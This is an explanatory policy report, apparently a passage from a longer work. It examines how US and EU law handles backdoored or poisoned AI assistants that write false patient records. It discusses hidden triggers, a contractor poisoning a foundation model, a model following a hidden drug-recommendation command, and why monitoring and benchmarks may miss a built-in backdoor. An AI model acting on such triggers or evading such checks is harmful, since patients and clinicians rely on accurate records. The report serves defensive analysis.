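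The evidence that attackers can poison models comes from laboratory studies, but every detection time in the table is the researchers' judgement. Their overall figures vary, from 6 to 12 months in the summary to "often 12-24+ months" in the conclusion. None of the eight attacks targets registration data directly. Refused claims would probably expose some false insurance entries within weeks, but a false emergency contact might go unnoticed until the clinic needed to ring the number.

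Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law slows detection. Finding a pattern means comparing many patients' records, and they write that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. They describe this as a practical obstacle, not a legal ban, since American and European rules both allow some use of data for running a health service or protecting its security. They note that this is their own reading and not legal advice. The difficulty seems least for a clinic that checks its entries against its own copies of insurance cards, and greatest for the 50 clinics in the earlier example, which would have to pool their data to find a pattern.

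The paper's main proposal is to run several different models on the same case and send disagreements to a person. The hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then watch for a rise concentrated in one group of patients or one period. The paper presents this as a theory that nobody has tested in a clinic, and lists the computing cost, the number of alerts and the rate of false alarms as unknown.

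Comparing the output of two models may suit insurance records better than the diagnoses it was proposed for. Radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases even in expert panels, but two models that read the same insurance card should produce the same number. Suppose an uncompromised second model also gets 2% of records wrong, independently of the first. The two would disagree on about 16,000 of the 400,000 visits. Staff who checked those 16,000 against the cards would find nearly all of the 200 altered records, even if the trigger were spread evenly.

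The calculation assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Ghafouri found that combining six judges raised the score only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Two assistants from different vendors may also run on the same foundation model, and so could share a backdoor and produce the same false entry.

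## How United States law treats clinical decision support

A hospital that can't tell whether someone has tampered with its assistant can't assume that a regulator has checked it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. It can require the maker of a device to show that the product is safe and effective, in many cases before selling it. But this power covers only devices, and in 2016 Congress removed several kinds of medical software from that category, including some of the software that advises clinicians and the software that handles registration and billing.

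Clinical decision support is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to inform decisions about care. Its current rules come from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added a list of exclusions to section 520(o) of the device law. This text is now in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. Decision-support software qualifies for exclusion only if it meets four criteria.

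### The four criteria

| Criterion | An assistant that would probably meet it | An assistant that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or monitors | Reads a radiologist's written report | Reads the X-ray itself |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Compares a patient's age and symptoms with a treatment guideline | Bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to an accepted source |
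| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments | Tells a patient which treatment to take |
| 4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Shows the patient data and the guideline it used | Warns of a possible stroke that needs action at once |

The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in a guidance document that is not legally binding. After two drafts, it published a final version in 2022 and revised it on 6 January 2026. On 29 January it issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which corrected two pages that still mentioned time-critical decisions under the third criterion. Time pressure now counts only under the fourth criterion, as two FDA officials explained in a March webinar (Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*,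 2026).

Most language-model assistants work on text, so they usually meet the first criterion. Software that analyses a single blood pressure reading can also meet it, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA also counts an image taken for another purpose as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical one. If Carla Mendes sent the clinic a holiday photo showing a rash on her son Owen's arm, an assistant that assessed the rash would not meet the criterion. An assistant that read the member number from a photograph of her insurance card would not be analysing a medical image. Sound raises the same problem, since the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from a recorded cough as a device. A scribe that only turns speech into a note makes no such diagnosis.

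The FDA lists demographic information as an acceptable input under the second criterion, alongside symptoms, certain test results and discharge summaries. The criterion covers the kind of information and whether accepted sources, such as textbooks or clinical guidelines, support its relevance to care, but not whether a particular patient's age is correct. The requirement for accepted sources could be harder to meet. An assistant that retrieves a published guideline can probably meet it, while one that relies only on its model's training would have trouble showing where its advice came from.

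The third criterion depends on the audience. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, which covers nurses and pharmacists but not Carla, and probably not the clerk at the front desk. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers is therefore a device. Software that drafts a reply for a nurse to edit could meet the criterion, but a chatbot that tells Carla how often Owen should use his inhaler could not. The FDA may still decline to act against the chatbot under its other policies, which exempt some lower-risk software from enforcement.

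The third criterion also excludes software that gives the professional a single directive, because Congress referred to supporting decisions. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The guidance's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules without new legislation.

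### What the fourth criterion asks for

The FDA recommends that developers give the professional four things:

- The purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for.
- The patient information it needs, where that should come from and how good it has to be.
- A plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, and on what data.
- The facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected" input.

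Software for time-critical decisions fails the requirement that a professional be able to review the basis for its recommendations, regardless of what it displays, because the professional is unlikely to have time to do so. The FDA's reasoning is based on the automation bias described earlier.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. Both products rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The first ranks cancer drugs, shows the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is not a device. The second ranks depression treatments but does neither of those things, so it is a device. A language-model assistant can be built to do what the first product does. Its vendor might find it harder to describe how the assistant was developed and tested, because a vendor that uses another company's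 foundation model may know little about the data used to develop it.

The part of the guidance most relevant to tampered records is its advice on flagging bad inputs. A blank birth date is easy to flag. If Owen's record says he is 16 and weighs 20 kg, software could flag the combination as unexpected. But a false age off by two years would look plausible, so the software would have no basis for flagging it. The advice is also not mandatory, and a compromised assistant that writes its own warnings could leave one out. Checking the inputs with ordinary code before they reach the model would be safer.

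### Billing, registration and patient records

A separate exclusion covers software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". The statute's examples include claims and billing information, appointment schedules, admissions and the determination of health benefit eligibility. The exclusion doesn't require the software to be accurate or a person to check its output. It took little authority away from the FDA, which had never regarded most of this software as a device, according to the agency's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019).

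Developers can apply the test themselves with an online FDA questionnaire. A developer who answers yes to the step *Is the Software Function Intended For Administrative Support* gets the result "likely not a device".

Another exclusion covers electronic patient records that store, transfer, convert or display "the equivalent of a paper medical chart". It has three conditions. Health care professionals or people they supervise must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The software must be certified under a federal health technology programme, although the FDA does not currently enforce device rules against software that lacks only this certification. The function must not be intended to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. A program that displays Owen's chart meets the last condition, but if it also reads the chart and suggests he has uncontrolled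 asthma, its developer would have to rely on the four criteria instead.

Legal scholars have found the exclusion for records hard to justify. The usual arguments for it are that record systems only inform decisions, don't touch the patient and change constantly, but *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?*, a 2022 book chapter, argues that the same is often true of devices. The chapter's own explanation is that record systems are interconnected, so one patient's record affects others and each system has to work for the sake of the whole. That interconnection may be a good reason to want a different regulator, but it also makes a false entry hard to contain.

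Congress allowed the FDA to bring some excluded software functions back under device law. To do so, the agency must find that using the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. The factors it must weigh include the likelihood and severity of harm if the software does not perform as intended, which could cover failures caused by tampering.

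This power covers patient records, the display of laboratory data and decision support, but not administrative software. A footnote in the FDA's 2019 guidance describes the power as if it also covered the administrative exclusion, but the statute names only the other three exclusions. The FDA could still regulate administrative software that met the criteria for class III, the highest-risk group of devices, but an insurance agent is unlikely to meet them.

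### Three products at Owen's clinic

The exclusions depend on what a software function is intended to do. A backdoor planted by an outsider doesn't change what the maker intended, so it probably doesn't change the product's legal status. The same goes for a false entry that the product only reads.

The first product recommends treatments based on a false age. Owen is six, but the birth year in his record makes him 16. An assistant reads his diagnosis and demographics and gives the paediatrician a list of treatments suitable for a teenager. The FDA's guidance includes a nearly identical function among its examples of software that meets the first three criteria. That function uses a patient's asthma diagnosis and demographics from the medical record to list approved asthma treatments. If the assistant also lets the paediatrician review the basis for its recommendations, it is not a device.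 Small changes to the product would alter that classification, but the false age is equally dangerous in every case.

| Version of the first product | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Lists several treatments for the paediatrician at a routine visit | Not a device |
| Recommends one drug, in a situation where only one is appropriate | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Recommends one drug where several would be appropriate | A device |
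| Tells emergency staff what to give during a severe asthma attack | A device |
| Sends the recommendation to Carla | A device, unless another FDA policy spares it |
| Also analyses a recording of Owen's breathing | A device |

The second product is an intake agent that replaces Carla's insurer with one that doesn't cover Owen. Registration, billing and eligibility checks are on the statute's list of administrative functions, so this agent is almost certainly not a device. Owen may go without his inhaler for a week while the clinic sorts out the refusal, but harm to the patient is not part of the test. The fourth criterion doesn't help him either, because it applies only to decision support.

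An agent that changed Owen's guardian or portal proxy would be harder to classify because the statute doesn't mention caregivers. The FDA could reclaim authority over the function by finding serious harm if it counts as part of the patient record, but not if it counts as part of admissions. The distinction could matter a good deal to a family with a court order against one parent.

The third product handles insurance and gives drug advice. The statute treats each function separately, so the FDA cannot regulate the insurance part as a device. If the drug advice goes to the paediatrician and meets the four criteria, neither part is a device. If the advice goes to Carla, the advice part is a device, and when the FDA assesses that part's safety, it may consider the effect of the insurance part.

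How much this helps depends on the connection between the two parts. An agent that could also edit birth dates could change the dose, and a reviewer would have good reason to look at that. A wrong insurer would affect drug advice less directly. For example, the assistant might suggest only the drugs that insurer pays for. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* explains when the agency intends to examine such effects. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA also notes that separating device functions from other functions can reduce risk, particularly for cybersecurity. Separation would stop a hijacked billing function from reaching the dosing software directly, but the dosing software could still read a birth date that the billing function had already changed.

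### Whether the clinician's review is independent

The fourth criterion matters most for the first product, because if the software meets all four, the FDA doesn't review it and the clinician is the main check. The argument for this arrangement is that judgment stays with a trained professional who knows things the software doesn't. If the software must show its inputs, a doctor treating a six-year-old would probably notice "age 16" above the list of drugs, a mistake that would stay hidden if the software only named a drug. The exclusion also lets clinics use simple tools, such as drug interaction alerts, without waiting for a federal review that might add little.

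A compromised assistant can supply a plausible basis for a false output. An assistant that followed a hidden command to recommend nifedipine, as a model did in tests by Hauke and colleagues, could cite a genuine guideline that includes the drug as one of several options, and a doctor who checked the citation would find that it was real.

Practice Fusion's opioid alert is a real example of the same problem. Its menu of pain treatments would probably have met the first three criteria, and a doctor could have compared it with the federal guidelines. But its designers didn't tell doctors why they chose those options, and no list of inputs would have revealed the reason.

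Which side is right depends largely on where the basis for a recommendation comes from. If the model writes the explanation, a tampered model can write a misleading one. If ordinary software displays the patient's data straight from the record and links to the official drug label, the model cannot alter either. The FDA recommends a direct link to a trusted source for drug-interaction alerts, but it generally lets developers choose their own method as long as the professional can review the basis independently. A stricter criterion could require that the displayed inputs and sources not pass through the model.

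Even that would fail when the record itself is false, because the screen would show the wrong age. The paediatrician in the room might catch the error, but a doctor renewing Owen's prescription from another building might miss it, with only the chart to go on.

The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to enable clinicians to do, whether or not they do it. The FDA says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, so a product could meet the criterion without anyone measuring how often doctors look at the basis for its recommendations.

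### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA asked 26 questions in the paper and accepted comments until 19 October.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices starts from a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts: it gives information, directs someone to act, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's examples put advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom of the grid. Advice on whether to go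 to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although it is only advice. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the FDA looks at substance over wording. An instruction may still count as an instruction if it includes "talk to your doctor", and a chat that begins with general information can become more directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this concern resembles the fourth criterion, though the grid and the four criteria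 do not match exactly.

### Testing an assistant as if it were a doctor

Nobody can test every question a user might type into a generative product. The FDA therefore suggests an approach based on how doctors are examined, since they qualify without facing every possible case. Developers would first run the finished product through standard tests, or benchmarks, and then confirm the results in realistic conditions. They could do this by running old patient data through the product, using it alongside a clinic's work with its outputs hidden, or, for some products, conducting a full clinical trial.

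Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks could cover. Several bear on the failures described in earlier sections:

- Whether the product stays within its role when someone tries prompt injection.
- Whether it handles weight-based doses, unit conversions and implausible values correctly.
- Whether it performs equally well for different demographic groups.
- For agents, whether it notices errors from its tools and stops for a person before an irreversible action.

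Running these tests would be better than buying a product on trust. A test of implausible values might catch an assistant that accepts a weight of 44 kg for a six-year-old without comment. The FDA also wants developers to test the final product in the form people will use, not just the underlying model. This matters because a backdoor may depend on the whole workflow. But none of the ten areas is specifically about hidden triggers.

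### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review and so has an interest in a cheaper process, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. It has proposed rerunning tests every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice.

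This is a good argument for accidental changes and a weaker one for tampering. Repeating a benchmark shows whether a product has changed since its first test, so a backdoor that was there from the start would look normal every night. Reviewing real outputs has a better chance. If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 2,000 visits and clinicians review 500 random outputs a month, the chance that a month's sample includes a triggered one is

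1 − (1 − 1/2000)^500 ≈ 22%

and over a year it is about 95%. The reviewers would still have to recognise the false output when they saw it, and patients would be exposed in the meantime.

Lenz, a device regulation specialist, doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA will go through with the exchange. She points out that the agency has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the ideas about testing before sale seem to fit existing ones.

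### Files on foundation models

The FDA suggests that companies could help developers who build on their foundation models by voluntarily giving the agency a confidential file, which the developers could refer to in their own applications. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known weaknesses, safety measures and a commitment to announce updates. Filing it would not amount to FDA approval of the model for any medical use, and each developer would still have to show that its own product was safe.

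The origin of the training data is useful to anyone worried about poisoning. A reviewer could see, for example, whether a model learned to fill in forms from a contractor's examples. But a general description of the data would probably not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents that the model company had missed, and a company that had tampered with its own model would be very unlikely to report it. The discussion paper acknowledges that companies have limited incentive to disclose. Innolitics suggests that some might disclose anyway to attract medical customers.

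### Agents, and the questions left open

The discussion paper includes separate questions about agents. According to Hall Render, it acknowledges that agents for documentation, care coordination, patient outreach and workflow support may fall outside the FDA's authority. Agents that control another device or take a clinically significant action raise extra questions. An agent that orders Owen's inhaler without anyone's approval might well be one of these. The intake agent that changes the insurer in his record probably would not be, and the FDA couldn't change that even by adopting every idea in the paper, because the exclusion is in the statute.

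The paper leaves much else undecided. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes it for not explaining which generative AI functions are devices, a threshold question for many developers. The paper also doesn't specify how much testing each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. The FDA didn't address whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Lenz points to a more basic gap. Developers normally test a device against criteria drawn from its design requirements, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing.

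Law firms and consultancies that work for device makers responded quickly in public and broadly welcomed the paper as an early chance to influence policy. Their comments concentrate on the cost of evidence, the timing of review and responsibility for model updates. Sampling real outputs would take up clinicians' time, and the FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share that work. Patients would bear more of the risk if the FDA accepted weaker evidence before sale. They and their families also have the most reason to notice a false guardian or insurer in a record.

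Formal policy may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency can set precedents through individual decisions. In December 2025 it cleared a product from UpDoc. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol runs behind it. With this design, a tampered model could still mislead the patient or pass a false answer to the protocol, but it couldn't rewrite the protocol's rules.

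## Rules on record accuracy, privacy, discrimination and payment

An intake agent that enters the wrong insurer in a patient's record is almost certainly not a medical device, so the FDA won't have checked it. Other rules, most of them older than language models, cover the record, the tools that influence care and the claims that clinics submit.

| Rule | Who must act | What starts the duty |
|---|---|---|
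| HIPAA Security Rule | Clinics, insurers and the vendors that handle patient data for them | Holding electronic patient data |
| HIPAA right to amend | The clinic or insurer that holds the record | A patient's request |
| Civil-rights rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Providers and insurers that receive federal health funding | Using a tool that supports clinical decisions |
| Health-IT certification | Suppliers of certified record software | Seeking or keeping certification |
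| False Claims Act | Anyone who sends, or causes, a false claim for federal money | Knowing the claim is false, or recklessly ignoring the signs |
| Medicare Advantage rules and California's SB 1120 | Insurers | Deciding that care isn't medically necessary |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI systems | Selling or using such a system, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Unauthorised changes under the HIPAA Security Rule

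The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the basis of American health privacy rules. Its Security Rule protects the integrity of records as well as their confidentiality. In its *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, the Department of Health and Human Services defines integrity to mean that nobody has altered or destroyed the data in an unauthorised manner.

The regulation dates from 2003 but applies fairly well to AI agents. The current version, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires clinics to limit access to "persons or software programs" with approved rights, and to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. It also asks for electronic checks that nobody has altered the data without authority. These checks are "addressable", which means a clinic may use a reasonable alternative if it documents why.

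These measures work best against an outsider who breaks in or a clerk who opens charts without a reason. They would do little about a backdoored intake agent that saves a false entry in the first place, and an electronic check would correctly show that the entry had not changed since.

The duty to analyse risks is more useful here. HHS expects clinics to assess threats to patient data thoroughly, and to reassess them when adopting new technology. A clinic would struggle to defend giving an agent write access without asking how someone might tamper with the agent. But the rule lets each organisation choose measures that are reasonable for its size and budget, so it probably wouldn't require a small practice to search for hidden triggers.

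HIPAA's separate duty to notify patients of a breach applies when someone has acquired, accessed, used or disclosed information in a way the privacy rules don't permit. A false proxy entry that let the wrong adult read Owen's notes would probably count as a breach, but a changed birth date that never left the clinic might not, even if it led to a wrong dose.

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. It would remove most of the "addressable" flexibility and require a technology inventory, vulnerability scans every six months and a yearly penetration test, in which testers try to break in. The proposal is not yet law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, and McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026)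 adds that the government now lists it as a "long-term action". Even the stricter version would mostly test networks and software, so a tester could satisfy it without ever asking the model to fill in a form.

### The right to have a record amended

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) sets out how patients can ask a clinic or insurer to amend its records about them, including billing records. The clinic or insurer has 60 days to act and may take one 30-day extension. If it agrees, it must link the correction to the affected entry. It must also make reasonable efforts to tell anyone the patient names, and anyone it knows to hold the old entry who might rely on it to the patient's detriment. Another clinic or insurer that receives such a notice must amend its own copy, so a patient's request can correct some copies that a hospital's own correction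 would miss.

A clinic can refuse to amend an entry that is accurate and complete. It can also refuse if another organisation created the entry, unless the patient has good reason to believe the creator is no longer available. Carla Mendes would therefore do better to write to the clinic, whose agent entered the wrong policyholder, than to the insurer that received the entry. If the clinic refuses, she can submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must include with later disclosures of the disputed entry.

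The correction process begins with a request, so it does nothing about tampering that the family hasn't noticed. A false guardian entry could also lead the clinic to question Carla's right to ask. The clinic only has to append or link the correction, so the old value may stay in the chart, where a summariser could pick it up again.

In November 2026, HHS changed the privacy rules, mainly to give patients quicker access to their records. Clinics will have 15 days to supply a copy instead of 30, and most organisations must comply by 19 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Changes To Speed Patient Access, Support Coordinated Care* (2026) lists no changes to patients' right to amend their records. Families may spot errors sooner, but clinics will have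 as long as before to fix them.

### Discrimination through decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's rule under that section (Federal Register, 2024) added 45 CFR 92.210, which bars providers and insurers from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the definition covers automated and non-automated tools, so it includes paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, providers and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use such characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

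The rule covers only clinical decisions. HHS explained when it issued the rule that it doesn't cover tools for billing, coding or scheduling. The rule therefore applies to an assistant that advises on Owen's asthma treatment, but probably not to an agent that only records his insurer. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the clinic in both cases.

The rule could expose one kind of tampering. A clinic that compared recommendations by language might notice if someone had set an advice tool to recommend less treatment for patients whose preferred language is Portuguese. But a clinic that reviewed only the vendor's documents could plausibly say it had made a reasonable effort, and the rule wouldn't cover a false age in one child's chart because that isn't discrimination.

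It's unclear how firmly HHS will enforce the rule. In spring 2025 the American College of Radiology reported that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of compliance resources from the web had made the department's intentions hard to judge. The rule remains in force, though, and in October 2026 an office within HHS used it to justify ending a different set of AI requirements.

### What vendors had to disclose

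That office is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes on data exchange, so ONC has influence over EHR suppliers. Since January 2025, a certified product that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. These include who built it, who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how its makers tested it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

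ONC proposed in December 2025 to drop them, and did so in its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, suppliers will no longer have to provide the 31 facts or carry out the related risk management, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, and kept those on privacy and security. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association had warned that dropping the security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to providers. It also wanted the AI disclosures kept.

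ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the civil-rights rule. Commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. That seems right, since doctors aren't expected to study how a vendor validated its model while treating patients. ONC's last argument also fails for registration agents, which neither the FDA's rules nor the civil-rights rule covers. But the disclosure rule probably didn't cover many of these agents either, because it applied to tools that predict or recommend.

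The disclosures alone would have caught little hidden tampering. A vendor with a secret sponsor, as Practice Fusion had, could lie about who paid, and a vendor whose supplier had tampered with the model wouldn't know about it. But hospitals could use the disclosures to compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool later did. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again at every model update.

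ONC wants future certification to favour connections that allow more than read-only access, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). If that happens, more outside software will be able to write to records.

### False claims on public money

The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Violators owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A false diagnosis that raises a Medicare payment could fall under the Act, and so could false coverage details that make Medicaid pay a bill it doesn't owe. Owen is insured through his mother's employer, so a false claim to his insurer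 would normally come under contract and state fraud law instead.

If a vendor secretly tunes a coding assistant to add diagnoses, the hospital submits false claims without knowing it, but the vendor has knowingly caused them and can be liable under the False Claims Act. The Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. This may be its most useful provision against hidden tampering, because a vendor's engineer can know about a trigger that no audit would find. It helps less when an outsider has poisoned the model without the vendor's knowledge, because no employee would know about it.

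A related law requires hospitals to report and return overpayments from Medicare or Medicaid within 60 days, even when they result from innocent mistakes. The 60 days start only once the hospital identifies the overpayment, and in Medicare the deadline can pause for up to 180 days during an investigation. Keeping the money past the deadline can itself lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

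### Automated refusals of care

Since 2024, federal rules have required the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or other suitable professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. Medicare officials say a plan may use an algorithm to help with these decisions but can't let it override the patient's history.

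California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar limits to health insurers under state regulation. An AI tool can't refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional can do that, after considering the patient's records and the treating provider's recommendation. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically and let the state inspect it. Inspectors could do so without first proving that the software had harmed someone, which few of the other rules here allow. Employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly are generally outside state insurance law, so SB 1120 wouldn't protect every Californian child in Owen's position.

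Both sets of rules depend on why the insurer refused the claim. If its software rejects the claim for Owen's inhaler because the member number matches nobody, no doctor has to review the refusal, because it wasn't based on medical necessity. A false insurance entry is most likely to cause this kind of refusal. When a doctor does review a claim, they may be reading the same false record.

A Medicare pilot suggests that human review changes many results when it happens. The pilot, WISeR, uses AI to help decide prior authorisations in six states under the original government-run Medicare. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or about 58%. This isn't an error rate, because the software may simply have passed doubtful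 cases to people, as it should. More worrying, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, partly over apparently inaccurate denials. It didn't announce this, and the public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

### The European Union's approach

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct errors, whether or not the patient has asked. A clinic that never checked its agent's entries could be in breach before any family complained.

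The EU AI Act also addresses tampering, and does so more specifically than any American rule described here. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model produce errors.

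The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in health insurance. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, including healthcare. An insurer's pricing model that used Owen's record would therefore be high-risk. The intake agent that wrote the false entry probably wouldn't be, because registration isn't on the list and the Act exempts many narrow procedural tasks.

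These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of EU amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the insurance ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help with detection before those dates, because a search for unequal treatment could also turn up tampering aimed at one group.

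### A model tampered with upstream

Suppose an employee at a contractor that supplies training examples plants a backdoor in a foundation model. A vendor uses the model to build an assistant that registers patients and suggests diagnosis codes, and a hospital buys it. For some members of one Medicaid plan, the assistant changes the patient's address and adds a diagnosis that raises the payment. Nobody at the model maker, the vendor or the hospital knows. After a year, a billing clerk notices that several patients share the same wrong address.

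The employee has probably committed several crimes, but investigators may never find out who it was. Responsibility then falls on four other parties roughly as follows, leaving aside their contracts.

| Party | What it probably has to answer for | What would make its position worse |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Careless screening of training data, if a court accepts that it owed patients a duty | Keeping quiet after finding the tampering |
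| Vendor | Its choice of model, the write access it gave the assistant and its own HIPAA duties | Ignoring similar complaints from several customers |
| Hospital | The accuracy of its records, its risk analysis and the repayment of Medicaid's money | Continuing to bill after the clerk's discovery |
| Signing clinician | The diagnosis in the signed note | Signing notes without reading them |

The model maker's duties under HIPAA depend on who runs the model. If the vendor sends patients' details to the maker's servers, the maker is normally a subcontractor under HIPAA, and must protect the data and report security incidents it learns of. If the vendor downloads the weights and runs the model itself, the maker never handles patient data, so HIPAA doesn't apply to the maker even though the backdoor is the same. Families could sue the maker for negligence, but American courts haven't settled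 how far product liability covers software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

The clinician never saw the address and is unlikely to be blamed for it, but coding rules and professional standards make whoever signs the diagnosis responsible for it. A court would usually ask what a reasonably careful clinician would have noticed. Experiments on automation bias suggest that careful clinicians miss many wrong suggestions, which might help defend a clinician who signed a plausible wrong diagnosis, but not one who signed an absurd one.

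The hospital has the most to do to correct the problem, although only the clinician did less to cause it. Once it has identified the overpayments, it must return the money, whoever was at fault. It must assess whether letters sent to the wrong address count as privacy breaches and, if so, notify the families. It also has to find the other false entries, and for that it would need to know the trigger. Only the model maker has much chance of working out the trigger, using the weights and the training data. HIPAA does not clearly require a maker that never handled patient data to help.

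A hospital could close part of this gap with a contract that requires the vendor to pass on any warning from the model maker, name the model version in use and pay for correcting records. A large hospital group might get those terms, but a three-doctor clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract, which often caps damages at a fraction of what a year of false entries could cost.

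### Existing law or new duties

Those who think existing law is enough can argue that the Security Rule already covers unauthorised changes by any technology and that the False Claims Act covers claims with false codes. Prosecutors brought a case against Practice Fusion without an AI statute. New duties would also cost money that small clinics and vendors don't have, and ONC has just abandoned one set of requirements, partly because few clinicians used the information they produced.

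There is a stronger argument against compulsory adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. As with testing before purchase, the testers could easily miss a rare trigger, and a certificate might make staff less careful.

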